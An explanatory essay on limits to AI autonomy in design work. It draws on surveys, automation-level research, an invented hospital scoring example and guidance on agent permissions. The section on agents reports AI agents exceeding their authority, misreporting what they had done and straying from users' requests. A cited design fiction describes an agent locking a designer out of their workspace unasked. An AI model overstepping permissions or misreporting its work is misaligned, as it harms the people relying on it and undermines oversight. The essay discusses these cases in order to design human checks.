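# Which design decisions should stay with people: limits on AI autonomy in creative work

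## What designers hand over when they use AI

Limits on AI autonomy in design are rules about which decisions a person must make when software can do much of the work. Studios write them for their own projects, and industries and professional bodies write them into binding or voluntary codes of practice for their members. These rules have become pressing because of generative AI, which produces text, images, layouts or models on request, and more recently because of AI agents, which act in software to pursue a goal over several steps without a request for each one. A designer may therefore see only the beginning and end of an agent's work.

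*The Centaur and the Minotaur*, a 2026 discussion paper by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew for the UK's Design Council, describes a London architecture studio working on a competition entry. An in-house AI tool has generated two hundred facade variations within the planning requirements, each optimised for solar gain, structural performance, material efficiency and visual impact. A junior architect thinks the scheme should also respond to the way the square outside empties after school pick-up and fills again at dusk, the memories of the old building that elderly residents of the next estate have shared, and the soft sheen of the nearby brickwork after rain. But the team has already built its shortlisting process around the two hundred options, and the design review is tomorrow. To include her points, the team would have to reopen the tool's inputs and the selection criteria and undo work it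 thinks is finished.

Whoever chose the inputs decided that solar gain counts. The tool produced options within those inputs. By shortlisting only from those options, the team decided that the winning facade would be one of them. The inputs left out the life of the square, though nobody had decided that it should not matter. This was an omission in framing, which is deciding what problem a design should solve, for whom, and what counts as success.

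If the junior architect keeps quiet, the cause might be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation against other evidence or one's own judgement. It might equally be her rank and the deadline. The scene comes from a real situation, according to the paper, but the paper names no studio, so the scene illustrates a problem without showing how common it is.

AI is common in design work. RIBA (2025), the professional body for architects in the UK, found that 41% of practices used AI in 2024 and close to 60% did a year later. These figures do not distinguish practices that draft bids with AI from those that generate facades with it. In digital design, Figma, which makes a widely used program for designing screens, surveyed more than 2,500 designers for its 2025 AI report. Ramalingam and colleagues report that 78% said AI made them more efficient and 32% said they could rely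 on its output. The 32% figure is more persuasive because Figma sells AI features and has no motive to understate designers' trust in AI.

### Five stages of a project

Most design projects involve five stages, which are framing the problem, generating ideas, choosing among them, producing the finished work and approving it, though designers often return to earlier stages. AI tools can now do some of the work in each stage. Most of the evidence about what they do comes from their makers, whose announcements are reasonably reliable about a product's features but not about its performance. Several of the newest features are still betas or previews.

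People still supply most of the content when framing a design problem, increasingly in a form that software can act on. Figma's Specs, new in October 2026, is a text editor in which teams set down requirements, goals and implementation details for both colleagues and AI agents, according to Graphische Revue's *Figma verbindet Design, Code und KI-Agenten*. In Forma Building Design, Autodesk's tool for early building design, the planning team defines the site and its constraints before any options appear, as Internet für Architekten's *Autodesk* explains. AI can also enter earlier. In another scene from the Design Council paper, a platform processed every user interview for the redesign of a public service and returned weighted themes with confidence scores. Weighting the themes already amounts to a claim about which problem matters most. The lead researcher had read the same interviews differently,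 and the project's sponsor, who already had the AI summary, asked why the two readings diverged.

Designers have the widest choice of tools for generating work. Adobe's agent develops mood boards, storyboards and concepts through conversation. According to heise online's *Figma expands screen design app with AI agent*, Figma's agent adapts layouts and creates design variants, and several agents can work in one file alongside several people. Forma automates parts of the work on facades, floor plans and housing units.

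When designers choose between options, software can compare them on whatever it can calculate. Forma shows daylight, hours of sun and carbon balance inside the model while architects compare schemes. Derek Onay, a lead product designer at Rocket Money, had Figma's agent rebuild an existing design in code so that he could check its interactions and the accessibility of basic screen components. Designers are less likely to notice some of the other choices they hand over. In its November release, Adobe (2026) offers a setting that lets the agent pick the image model, and presents the range of models as a way to explore different aesthetics. A designer who leaves that setting on automatic has handed over a small decision about style.

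Agents take on the most work in production. Adobe's *More time to spend on your craft* (2026) lists the tasks behind a campaign or an illustration: organising assets, preparing files, adapting work to new formats, updating versions, managing feedback and getting everything ready for delivery. In June Adobe (2026) began rolling out an agent for this kind of multi-step work in Photoshop, Illustrator, InDesign, Premiere and Frame.io. The user describes an outcome and the agent runs the steps. By November Adobe was previewing a connection that lets other companies' agents change native project files, according to TV Technology's *Adobe Upgrades Creative Suite*.

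Figma's agent can turn a drawn screen into a working prototype, and a new integration adds a database, file storage and user authentication. The result may look like a product, but Exame's *Figma leva código à tela de design* (2026) cautions that generating a first version is not the same as reviewing it, and that the version may not be ready for use.

Vendors' wording needs the closest reading when it describes sign-off. Adobe's Plan Mode lets a user read, edit and approve the agent's plan before work starts, or skip that and let the agent run. A user who approves a plan does so before there is any result to examine. Adobe's always-on agents, still in preview, can check quality in the background while the user is away. For manufacturers, Autodesk (2026) says it will soon offer "Agentic PLM" (product lifecycle management, the software that tracks a product's data and changes), in which change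 orders "route themselves" and "approvals move without chasing". That could mean that a request reaches the responsible engineer faster, or that some requests no longer reach an engineer at all. The difference is large where a named person holds professional duties. Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, gives the reason for caution in a company release (Autodesk, 2026), saying that "'probably right' is wrong" for people who design and make things.

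### Doing the work and deciding

According to Budd (2026), in *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design*, digital designers usually decide very little about a product, even if they draw all of it, for reasons unrelated to AI. Product managers frame the problem, engineers say what is feasible or affordable, and designers make the result clearer and more usable without changing the plan too much. Designers can see that a sign-up flow is broken, but they often lack the power to get it fixed.

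At Zaha Hadid Architects, by contrast, people define the brief, set the constraints and evaluate the concept images that AI generates. The architects take only 10 to 15% of these images forward to 3D modelling. Ramalingam and colleagues call a human-led arrangement a centaur and a machine-led one a minotaur, and they present the firm as a centaur. The rejection rate shows that somebody is choosing, but it is weaker evidence that the architects frame the problem, because the London studio could also reject nine in ten of its two hundred facades without ever revisiting the inputs.

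When AI speeds up production, the difference between doing the work and making the decisions becomes easier to see. Loredana Crisan, Figma's chief designer, said in October that people now write 17 times as many lines of code as in the past but put out only 1.3 times as many releases, according to InternetUA's *Дизайнерський стартап Figma анонсує нові революційні функції* (2026). She attributes the gap to people writing much of the code to find out what the product should be. She gave no baseline for either number, and Figma benefits from that interpretation. But if she is even roughly right, capping AI's share of the work would do little to settle who decides what a studio releases, so a useful limit has to name the decisions that stay with people.

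### Reasons for limits

One argument for limits is that design gets worse without them. AI output can look complete and still miss what a place or its users need, and designs by different people may become more alike when everyone relies on the same models. The 2025 *State of AI in Design* report, which drew on a survey of over 400 designers, warned of a market full of generic "AI slop". In RIBA's report, May Winfield, a construction lawyer at the engineering firm Buro Happold, raises the more dangerous possibility that an architect asks a generative tool whether a design is buildable and safe, and the tool wrongly confirms that it is.

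Even if AI produced good work, responsibility would still be a concern. When AI generates a design that a designer reviews and a client approves, each person can say someone else was responsible. Ramalingam and colleagues say that in such projects "at no point did anyone actually decide" on the design's purpose or whom it should serve. Software cannot pay damages or lose a licence. If a rule assigns a decision to a named person, the client at least knows whom to ask.

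Using AI in design also affects people outside the contract, including the artists and architects whose work went into the training data, and the users and neighbours who will live with the result. Muyiwa Oki, RIBA's president until 2025, asks in his foreword where the training data came from, who controls the algorithm and who owns the output, and concedes that the answers are still forming. Ramalingam and colleagues cite RIBA figures showing that almost 70% of architects believe AI increases the risk of their work being imitated.

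Another concern is skill. Junior designers learn judgement by summarising research, sketching and writing first drafts, and studios can now automate much of that work. If they do, the people who should be able to overrule an AI system in ten years may never have had the practice. This argument can justify keeping a task with a person even where AI does it equally well today, so it is the hardest of the four to reconcile with a deadline.

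### Reasons against them

Every decision that a rule reserves for a person takes time that somebody has to pay for. Zaha Hadid Architects has reported productivity gains of up to 50% in mid-stage design, and says it can now produce two or three times as many high-quality proposals for competitive bids. These are the firm's own figures, but it still keeps tight control of selection, so some limits evidently leave room for savings. For a small practice on a fixed fee, several rounds of compulsory review might use up whatever AI had saved.

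Many people who need design never hire a designer. A café owner who wants a menu can now use Canva, which claims 220 million users, or Google's Pics, which generates graphics from text prompts inside the company's office software. The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you* describes both. Adobe's *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* (2026) similarly argues that having to learn professional tools "raised the barrier to entry". Adobe has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument holds regardless. A rule requiring a professional's approval would add an expense for the café owner and bring little benefit.

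Professional bodies also have their own interest in such limits, because they represent people who earn a living from the decisions that a code would reserve for people. In RIBA's figures, more than nine in ten architects reject the idea that AI could substitute for professional decision-making. They may well be right, but they would have reason to say so even if they were wrong, and a client is entitled to ask whether a limit protects the public or the profession's income.

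The remaining objection is that AI judgement may improve until human checks make results worse. The usual precedent is chess, where teams of humans and computers were the strongest players in the world for roughly a decade, but the human now adds little. Ramalingam and colleagues accept this history but reply that design involves competing values and missing information, whereas a game has fixed rules and an objective result. Their reply is stronger for some decisions than for others. Daylight and carbon have measurable answers, and AI could become the better judge of them within a few years while a rule written around the tools of 2026 still leaves people in charge. There is no measurable answer to what the square outside the competition site is for, and it is much less clear what it would mean to decide that better.

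## Listing the decisions and setting a limit for each

A project plan lists tasks, so a team that wants to limit AI first has to work out which decisions each task involves. Suppose a hospital hires a studio to redesign its website and corridor signs. (This example and the scores further down are invented.) "Translate the signs" is one line in the plan, but somebody has to decide which languages to include, which word to use for each department and whether the result is good enough to print.

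The procedure is to list the decisions, test each one and class it as reserved, approved or delegated. A named person makes each reserved decision, though AI may inform it. AI proposes each approved decision, and a person must accept it before it takes effect. AI makes delegated decisions within stated limits, and people check a sample afterwards. To tell the classes apart quickly, a team can ask what happens if everyone is away for a day. Reserved decisions stay open, approved ones wait as proposals, and delegated ones go ahead.

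Each entry on the list works best as a question that two competent people might answer differently, next to the name of whoever answers it now. Some entries will have no name, like the London studio's omission of the square or a choice of image model left on automatic. To find these, the team has to check inputs, templates and default settings as well as the meetings where people remember deciding something. At the hospital, the team might find a website template that makes the donation button the largest on the home page.

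A team can't list every design decision, and trying to record details as small as spacing would delay the work. It seems reasonable to list only the decisions where someone outside the studio would notice a wrong choice or be harmed by it.

### Dividing a decision into parts

Research on automation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Software can take over each to a low or high degree. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the type of automation as the part of the work that the machine supports, and the level as how far control has moved from the person to the machine.

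A single yes or no to "AI translation" would not let the studio set a different limit for each step in translating the hospital's signs. AI could collect every term on the existing signs and compare possible translations with very little supervision. One of the hospital's interpreters could then decide on the wording. The studio may want a person to send the file to the sign maker, even if AI did most of the earlier work.

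An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. Two neighbouring levels in the middle matter for design software. At the first, the computer acts if the person approves. At the second, it acts unless the person objects within a set time. Only the first requires a person's approval, though a vendor could describe both as human approval. At the second, a proposal goes through even if the reviewer is away and never sees it.

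Parasuraman and colleagues judge a division of work mainly by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the risks of a wrong action are secondary criteria. These criteria suit a system whose purpose is already clear. In design, people often disagree about the purpose, so the hospital's list also needs tests for value judgements and personal rights.

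Evidence on how well such divisions predict results is mixed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task. While the automation worked, they benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. People who generated options jointly with the system also performed significantly worse than when either the person or the system did so alone. This result is a reason to doubt that sharing every step between a person and AI is a safe compromise, although the sample was small and supervising a simulation is very different from designing a sign.

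Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Response to Kaber*, accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where results probably depend on more than how people process information. In a studio, rank and deadlines would likely matter too. The four functions are therefore more useful for finding decisions than for predicting what will happen when people and software share them. *What to Automate* adds that automation has often reduced efficiency, performance and safety, typically because designers fixed its type and level in advance. A class should therefore be listed with the conditions for changing it. If the interpreter leaves halfway through the project, someone has to notice that the translations no longer have a competent approver.

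*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Human Agency Scale, which rates how much human involvement a task needs to go well. At H1 an AI agent needs no human involvement, at H3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the task depends on a person throughout. The scale complements the levels used for self-driving cars, which rate how much the machine does.

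How much a person is involved in the work doesn't determine who has the final say. A designer and an agent could work on the signs as equal partners at H3 while the interpreter keeps the final say, or while nobody has it. A studio needs the three classes to record who has the final say, even if it already knows how the designer and the agent will share the work.

### What people want

To apply their scale, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers about their own jobs and interviewed 52 AI experts (Stanford University, 2025). Workers felt positive about automating 46.1% of tasks, rating their desire for it above 3 on a five-point scale. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%, according to the Stanford SALT Lab's project site. Across all sectors, the most common concerns were lack of trust (45%), job loss (23%) and the absence of a human touch (16.3%).

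The 17.1% figure describes whole tasks, many of which mix dull work with interesting choices. A designer who refuses to automate "prepare the campaign" might gladly hand over the resizing. The survey also predates the design agents that Adobe and Figma released in 2026, and better tools could reduce distrust, the most common fear.

For *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) gave ten UK professionals a set of 21 cards presenting a design fiction, a made-up story about a product that might exist soon. In the story, a small team designs a hiking app with Idy, an AI agent that sorts reference images, merges ideas and sometimes steps in without being asked. Seven participants were researchers, two were working product or interface designers, and one managed communications projects.

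Participants were glad to let an agent handle filing, renaming and meeting notes, but they were warier when it acted on an idea. On one card, a designer records a thought aloud while cooking, and the agent, Idy, turns it into images before the meeting. "Dylan", a design researcher, said he would want to be in control at that stage. On another card, Idy locks a tired designer out of the workspace for a day. "Julia", also a researcher, said she would welcome an agent's surprises while exploring with little at stake, but not when she had a goal, a plan and a deadline. The participants thought an agent's autonomy should vary with the stage of the work and the stakes.

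Varying an agent's autonomy with the stakes makes sense, but varying it by stage is riskier if the agent gets more freedom early on, when designers feel they are only exploring. The London studio chose its inputs early, and that choice ruled out more designs than any later review could have.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also propose an untested framework for rating the person and the agent on five dimensions: the cognitive complexity of the task, collaboration, creative agency, responsibility and involvement. Separating these is useful because they can vary independently. However, when the researchers apply the framework to organising reference material, they give the designer moderate responsibility and the agent high responsibility, which they define as full accountability for decisions and results. An agent that loses the images cannot answer to a client for it, so a studio that borrows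 the framework should rate only people on responsibility.

The public is less protective of creative work than designers are. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole thing, from none (0) to all of it (4). Creative work averaged 1.93, just under "a moderate amount". Travel scored highest at 2.40 and mental health lowest at 1.51. Creative work scored almost the same as physical health (1.95) and workplace tasks (1.96), so these respondents did not treat it as a special case. They were rating tasks that AI would do for them, such as drafting a story or mocking up a design, so their stake in the result differs from that of a patient reading a hospital sign.

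Respondents who wanted any automation then described how the AI should do the task. In only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers did people explicitly reserve review, approval or the final decision for themselves, while in 48.0% they asked the AI to carry out the work itself. The 8.8% figure does not measure how many people want oversight, because the question did not mention oversight and people who wanted no automation never saw it. In two thirds of the answers, people asked for help or collaboration, and many of them may have assumed they would decide. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. That may be right, but the quotations in the paper support it better than the count does.

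### Why preferences do not settle the limits

People's preferences help show which limits they will tolerate, but they are poor evidence of where limits belong. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of wanting automation. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more desired automation, and people who had already used AI for a task also wanted more. But once the analysis controlled for other factors, desired automation did not measurably depend on whether respondents were concerned about privacy or thought a task affected the well-being of people they cared about.

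These are averages over imagined situations, mostly outside design, but they suggest that if a studio set limits by asking its staff, the limits would loosen as people grew used to the tools, even if the tools had not become more reliable. Staff might also give little weight to the effect on patients.

Professionals also have a personal stake in which decisions stay with people. Most participants in the design fiction study wanted clients to have a separate view of the work, and some did not want clients on the AI platform at all. They may have been thinking of the quality of the design or of their own position, and it is hard to tell which from an interview. For nearly half of the tasks in the Stanford study, workers wanted more human agency than the experts thought technically necessary. Workers know things about their jobs that AI experts do not, but they also risk losing those jobs.

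The arrangement people like may not work well. Many say they want a partnership with AI, but in the simulated control task, people and AI generating options together got worse results than either did alone. A studio should ask its staff what they want, since they will have to follow the rules, and then test each decision on grounds other than preference.

### Scoring the hospital's decisions

The studio and the hospital could score each decision from 0 to 3 on five criteria: how much the answer depends on a value judgement, how much harm a wrong answer could do, how hard it would be to reverse, how hard it is for a person to check, and how much it affects personal rights such as consent and privacy. As a starting rule, a 3 on any criterion reserves the decision for people. Otherwise, a person must approve the decision if its total is 4 or more, and the team can delegate it to AI if the total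 is lower. The cut-off of 4 is arbitrary, and a studio would need to test it on a few past projects.

| Decision | Value judgement | Harm | Difficulty of reversal | Difficulty of checking | Personal rights | Total | Class under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the home page shows first | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 | Reserved |
| Translating a sign | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Approved |
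| Using a patient's photograph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Reserved |
| What the signs call the psychiatric department | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Approved |
| Deleting recordings of visitors on the agreed date | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Reserved |
| Resizing images for phones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Delegated |

Translating a sign and using a patient's photograph both total 6, but for different reasons. A bad translation could send a sick person to the wrong floor, and the studio may have nobody who can read it. The photograph is easy to check, because the hospital either has a signed consent form or doesn't. But without consent, the studio has no right to use the picture, however good it is. Adding up the scores lets the easy check offset the missing consent. There are 135 ways to reach a total of 6 on these five tests, and 90 of them include at least one 3, so you can tell little about the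 kind of decision from the total alone.

If the team reserves anything with a 3, the decision about the photograph stays with people, but the team can also see that the entry needs splitting. Only the patient can decide whether the hospital may use the picture. The art director can choose which of the permitted pictures suits the page, with or without suggestions from AI, because that is a matter of taste. Cropping could then be delegated with a stated limit, for instance that no crop may show the name on a wristband. The patient would also decide whether a generative tool may alter their face, since somebody who agreed to a photograph has not necessarily agreed to that.

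The same rule gives the wrong result for the recordings. Suppose the studio filmed visitors finding their way around the building and promised to delete the footage after ninety days. Deletion is permanent, so it scores 3 and the rule reserves it for people. But people already made that decision when they agreed on the ninety days. If somebody has to delete each file by hand, somebody will forget, and the studio will break its promise. Deleting the files automatically on the date protects the visitors better, and a simple timer can do it without any AI.

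The rule is too permissive about the name of the psychiatric department. If a sign reads "Psychiatry", everyone in the corridor can see where the person following it is going, but a gentler name may leave people lost. The decision has the highest total in the table, and the highest possible without a 3, yet the rule still allows AI to propose the name. One more point on any test would change the class. A former patient might well give the value judgement a 3 where a designer gives it a 2, so it matters who does the scoring. A studio in a hurry would also have a reason to give a 2.

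The rule also becomes stricter with each added test. Five tests have 1,024 possible sets of scores, and 781 of them, about 76%, contain a 3. A sixth test would raise that to 82%. Real sets of scores will include 3s less often than this, but a committee that keeps adding tests will reserve more decisions even if no one has argued for reserving more.

A better rule would distinguish between the tests. A 3 for value judgement or personal rights means that someone in particular is entitled to decide, however good the software becomes. A 3 for harm, reversal or checking means that a mistake would be serious or hard to catch. The team should then ask whether a person would make fewer mistakes, and whether it could lower the score by changing the process, for example by printing one trial sign before ordering three hundred. A high total without a 3 can be a warning that the team should discuss the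 decision before classing it.

Whichever rule the team uses, it should name someone able to make the decision. If the translation is reserved for a designer who does not read the language, the designer can sign it off but cannot catch its errors. Requiring approval can also fail because automation bias may lead even a competent interpreter to accept the two-hundredth proposal without reading it properly. Some tasks may also stay with people for reasons the five tests do not measure, such as their value in training junior staff.

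### What an agent may do

An AI agent makes it harder to list decisions in advance. If the studio asks an agent to update the outpatient pages, the agent has to decide which pages to include, whether to correct an old phone number, whether to email the clinic about it and whether to put the new version online. Nobody can foresee all of these decisions. But the agent can take only a limited number of kinds of action, so the studio can set separate permissions for editing, sending messages, publishing, spending money and deleting.

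For the hospital, the agent might edit copies of pages in a working folder but not the originals. It could draft an email to the sign maker for a person to send, and publish to a test version of the website that only the team can see. It could move files to an archive but not empty the archive, and it could not spend any money. If the fixed timer deletes the visitors' recordings, the agent does not need permission to delete anything.

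Users set similar limits in an experiment reported in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026). Twenty computer science students each did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They trusted it least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted to be asked first (4.65). They did not react the same way when it checked which version of an assignment to hand in, although the stakes were higher. The paper suggests that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to outsiders.

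That is plausible, though only the email task combined the two features. In the assignment task the agent gave advice and handed nothing in, so the students may have minded advice less than action. Either way, the result supports separate permissions for drafting and sending. The students also showed what the paper calls delegation regret. They could rate the result a success and still be unhappy that the agent had acted without showing them first. For a studio, that would mean good output doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its limits.

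*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) explains why telling an agent what not to do, the obvious alternative to permissions, is a weak limit even when the agent tries to comply. Instructions in ordinary language leave gaps, and the agent fills them with its own reading of what the user wanted. The paper identifies 23 types of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, including cases where agents exceeded their authority, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without getting anywhere. Only 4,367 posts described a failure, but that count doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people post when something has annoyed them. Most of the posts also came from programmers.

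The same researchers then questioned 73 experienced users, who judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. Users who had never encountered a particular failure judged it harder to notice than users who had. A studio new to agents is therefore in a poor position to rely on catching mistakes as they happen.

Clearer instructions would close some of the gaps, but an agent may also depart from what the user asked for. One Reddit user cited by Mittal and colleagues complained of having to babysit an agent that strayed from requests so often that the work took several times longer than doing it by hand. A single complaint cannot show how common this is, and the requests may have been less clear than the user thought. It is still a reason not to rely on a sentence in a prompt to enforce a limit.

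It is safer to set the limit in the agent's account permissions than in its instructions. If the account can't publish, an agent that misreads or ignores its instructions produces an unwanted draft that patients never see. For a reserved decision, the account should be unable to carry out any answer. For an approved decision, the account should get permission for a single action, and only after a person has seen the exact page or email, not just a plan for it. For a delegated decision, the account can have standing permission limited to one folder or one budget.

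Permissions also have gaps. If a website rebuilds itself whenever a file changes, an agent that can edit files can also publish changes. An agent that cannot spend money but can send email may still be able to place an order. An agent allowed to edit clinic times can also enter a wrong one, so the studio still needs people to check the agent's work.

It is easy to underestimate how much checking this takes. Suppose an agent has updated a large website and 2% of the pages now contain an error. Someone who reads 20 pages at random has about a one in three chance of finding an error. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 150 pages, assuming they spot every error they see. The hospital may prefer to use software to compare the clinic times and phone numbers on every page with its own records, and have people read a sample of pages to check the wording.

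Supervision also involves more than reading samples. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced software developers work with coding agents and found seven stages of supervision: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating the agent's reusable guidance. Design teams may divide the work differently, but they should expect to spend time on most of these stages. Some developers saved effort by having other agents do part of the supervising. A studio could do the same, but the decision would count as delegated only if people still checked a sample themselves.

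## Framing the problem and writing the brief

People at the hospital could agree that visitors get lost and still disagree about what the studio should fix. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a building where employees complain about slow elevators. (LLMs are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.) Speeding up the elevators would make them unsafe, but if the problem is that waiting is frustrating, a designer can improve the waiting area. Each version of the problem has its own measure of success, and a team that counts seconds per trip will reject a better waiting area because it doesn't make trips faster.

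The main argument for keeping framing with people is that a frame determines whose needs count, and the team judges every later choice against it. If the hospital wants fewer missed appointments, the studio can neglect visitors who have come to see a relative, but it can't if the hospital wants nobody to get lost. The hospital can't choose between these aims by measurement, so the frame would score a 3 for value judgement and become a reserved decision.

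*On the nature of designer autonomy* (Sawant, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, draws on earlier design research to describe framing as a political act in which designers select some values and exclude others. Sawant divides a designer's autonomy into authenticity (acting on one's own beliefs without manipulation) and agency (being able to put those beliefs into practice independently). A designer who reads an AI summary and then writes the brief alone has agency. It is harder to tell whether the brief is authentic, because the designer's beliefs about the problem may have come from the summary. Clients and colleagues influence those beliefs too, so the worry is specifically about influence that the designer doesn't notice.

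Sawant used an AI tool to frame a problem and then analysed the experience, a method called autoethnography. Four things mattered: controlling the pace, having a sense of one's role and responsibility, understanding the tool, and holding an explicit moral and political position. One person's account can't show how common these effects are, but a studio can check for them in its own work. Pace is probably the easiest to control, since a team can decide when to open the AI tool.

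### Centaurs and minotaurs

The Design Council paper defines a centaur arrangement as one in which designers frame the problem and generate the options, and AI only supports their analysis. In a minotaur arrangement, people choose from options generated by AI. Ramalingam and colleagues place most practice between the two. They accept that AI can go first on well-defined optimisation tasks, but want people to lead on what a design is for, whose needs it serves and what it means. They offer six questions for auditing a project.

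| Question | Centaur | Minotaur |
|---|---|---|
| Who frames the problem? | Designers study users, site and constraints before they use AI | Training data and prompts shape the problem, and nobody consciously chooses it |
| Where do options come from? | AI varies a direction that designers have set | AI generates the options and designers pick |
| Who owns the assumptions? | Designers bring out their own and the AI's, and settle conflicts explicitly | Nobody sees or challenges the AI's assumptions |
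| What can the machine not see? | Designers look for missing users, memories and contexts | The scale of the analysis hides what it leaves out |
| How is work sequenced? | People form a view, then use AI to test and extend it | People respond to AI output that they saw first |
| Who bears responsibility? | Designers can explain their decisions from a record | Nobody can locate the decision among those who prompted, reviewed and approved |

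The definition and the table differ on the second question. Under the definition, designers generate the options themselves, but at Zaha Hadid Architects, the paper's example of a centaur, AI generates the concept images. The table allows for this, so it is the better guide for a studio.

Ramalingam and colleagues put most weight on the fifth question. They advise designers to form and state their own judgement before anyone presents the AI's synthesis, because once people have seen a fluent analysis, anyone who disagrees has to justify disagreeing. This is plausible, but the support they cite is thin. Stanford research found that AI systems work best when their makers design them around how people will use them, but that doesn't establish whether designers or the AI should go first.

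### Writing the frame before asking AI

For the hospital, the studio could begin with a day or two of first-hand research. Its designers would follow visitors who agree to it from the entrance, and talk to the porters, because lost people tend to ask them for directions. AI could transcribe the interviews and fetch old complaints, but it shouldn't rank or summarise them yet.

Each designer then privately writes what they think the problem is. If they talk first, the most senior person's view may steer the others, as an AI summary would. The team uses these notes to write a single page that states the problem, the people it affects, the people the project will not serve and what would count as success. The page also lists the assumptions, each with its source and a result that would prove it wrong. One entry might read, "Visitors get lost because the signs use medical words. Four of the eleven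 people we followed stopped at 'Otorhinolaryngology'. If just as many get lost on the floor with plain names, this assumption is wrong."

Once the page has a date and the name of the person who will approve it, the team can give it to AI along with the transcripts and ask AI to challenge it. The team might ask which interviews contradict the second assumption, or who uses the building at night. The team notes which objections it accepted and why. If AI's objections never lead to a change on the page over several projects, the team has probably stopped taking the exercise seriously.

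Some evidence supports asking AI for questions rather than a rewrite. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to invent new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. In two modes, participants wrote an initial idea before AI responded. In one, AI rewrote the idea. In the other, it offered three alternatives drawn from analogies with other fields, then asked questions about the one the person chose. Raters from a carmaker's innovation department judged the ideas from both modes better than unaided ones, by 0.55 standard deviations with rewriting and 0.36 with questions. But the ideas developed through questions were more varied, by 0.76 standard deviations, and people felt more strongly that the ideas were theirs.

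The researchers also read a sample of 20 conversations from each mode. In the rewriting mode, 90% of people accepted the AI's version without developing it further. One participant in the question mode proposed using car cameras for video calls, learned from the AI that the cameras can see in low light, and turned the idea into a way of detecting threats. But participants found answering questions harder, rating the mental effort at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for rewriting.

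In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products for university students, and AI questions and one-shot rewriting improved quality by almost the same amount. This time, people who chatted with an unmodified AI produced more varied ideas than those who answered an AI's questions. Neither task involved framing a problem, so a studio should treat questions as a sensible default that it can drop if they don't help.

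### When the AI version arrives first

In the Design Council's public service redesign case, AI found patterns across regions and shifts in language over time, which Ramalingam and colleagues call a genuine analytical achievement. But it could not explain why the patterns occurred or how much they mattered for the design. The trouble started when the sponsor received the AI output separately from the researchers' analysis. The lead researcher had two decades of experience in the sector, but he felt he was being defensive when he disagreed with the AI summary. The team corrected this by having the researchers give their judgement before the AI synthesis.

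The paper is written from the researchers' side and doesn't establish whose reading was right. Twenty years in a sector can also make someone slow to notice that users have changed. Delivering the two readings separately may have done as much harm as the order. If the sponsor had received both in one document, with the disagreements marked and the relevant interviews attached, the discussion could have been about the interviews. Combining the readings would also have taken less work than rearranging the research.

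A studio often can't frame the problem before AI is involved, because the client has already used it to write the brief. In Digiday's *Agencies find AI overuse is leading to brief bloat*, Nadja Bellan-White, North American chief executive of the advertising agency M&C Saatchi, estimates that clients used AI to write 85% of the briefs they sent. She describes documents of hundreds of pages, full of jargon but with little vision. Another executive, speaking anonymously, complained of disjointed briefs that weren't tied to a marketing goal. These briefs may also hurt clients. Foley (2026), in *Your AI-written brief might wreck your brand's chances*, reports that design agencies used to take a chance on interesting founders but are stopping because of AI-written briefs.

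The 85% figure is one executive's guess. Firmer evidence comes from a survey by the advertising software company Basis Technologies, which found that 56.4% of marketers and agencies use AI to build strategy, media or creative briefs, though that could mean anything from checking a paragraph to generating the whole document. Clients also wrote bad briefs before they had AI, and according to Digiday, there was an industry campaign to improve them at the start of the decade. Nobody in these reports compared briefs written with and without AI.

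Still, AI may well make this fault worse. Writing a long brief by hand is tiring, so the writer eventually has to leave something out. With AI, adding another audience or objective takes almost no effort. The result looks thorough, but the client has put off deciding which audience matters most, and the studio may end up deciding by accident when it draws the home page.

The warning signs are fairly easy to test for: the client can't name anything the project will not do, the person who sent the brief has to look up why a requirement is there, or figures have no source. Unsourced figures can be expensive. In a survey of 150 British marketers that Digiday cites, 29% said inaccurate or misleading insights had cost their companies money. Bellan-White recommends shutting the laptops and talking, because people then have to know what they are talking about. For the hospital, the studio might learn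 more from half an hour with whoever commissioned the signs than from the brief. It could then write the one-page frame from that conversation and send it back for approval.

### Interview summaries and simulated users

Even an accurate summary of interviews can distort how the problem is framed. Suppose the studio interviews 200 visitors and ten can't read the signs because of poor eyesight. If the software weights themes by how many people mention them, eyesight gets 5% and may rank well below parking. A confidence score doesn't correct this, since it can show that ten people very likely described the same problem but not how serious it is for them. Researchers therefore need to trace each theme back to what people said and read some whole interviews, including ones that fit no theme. They should also ask which rare problems would stop someone from getting treatment.

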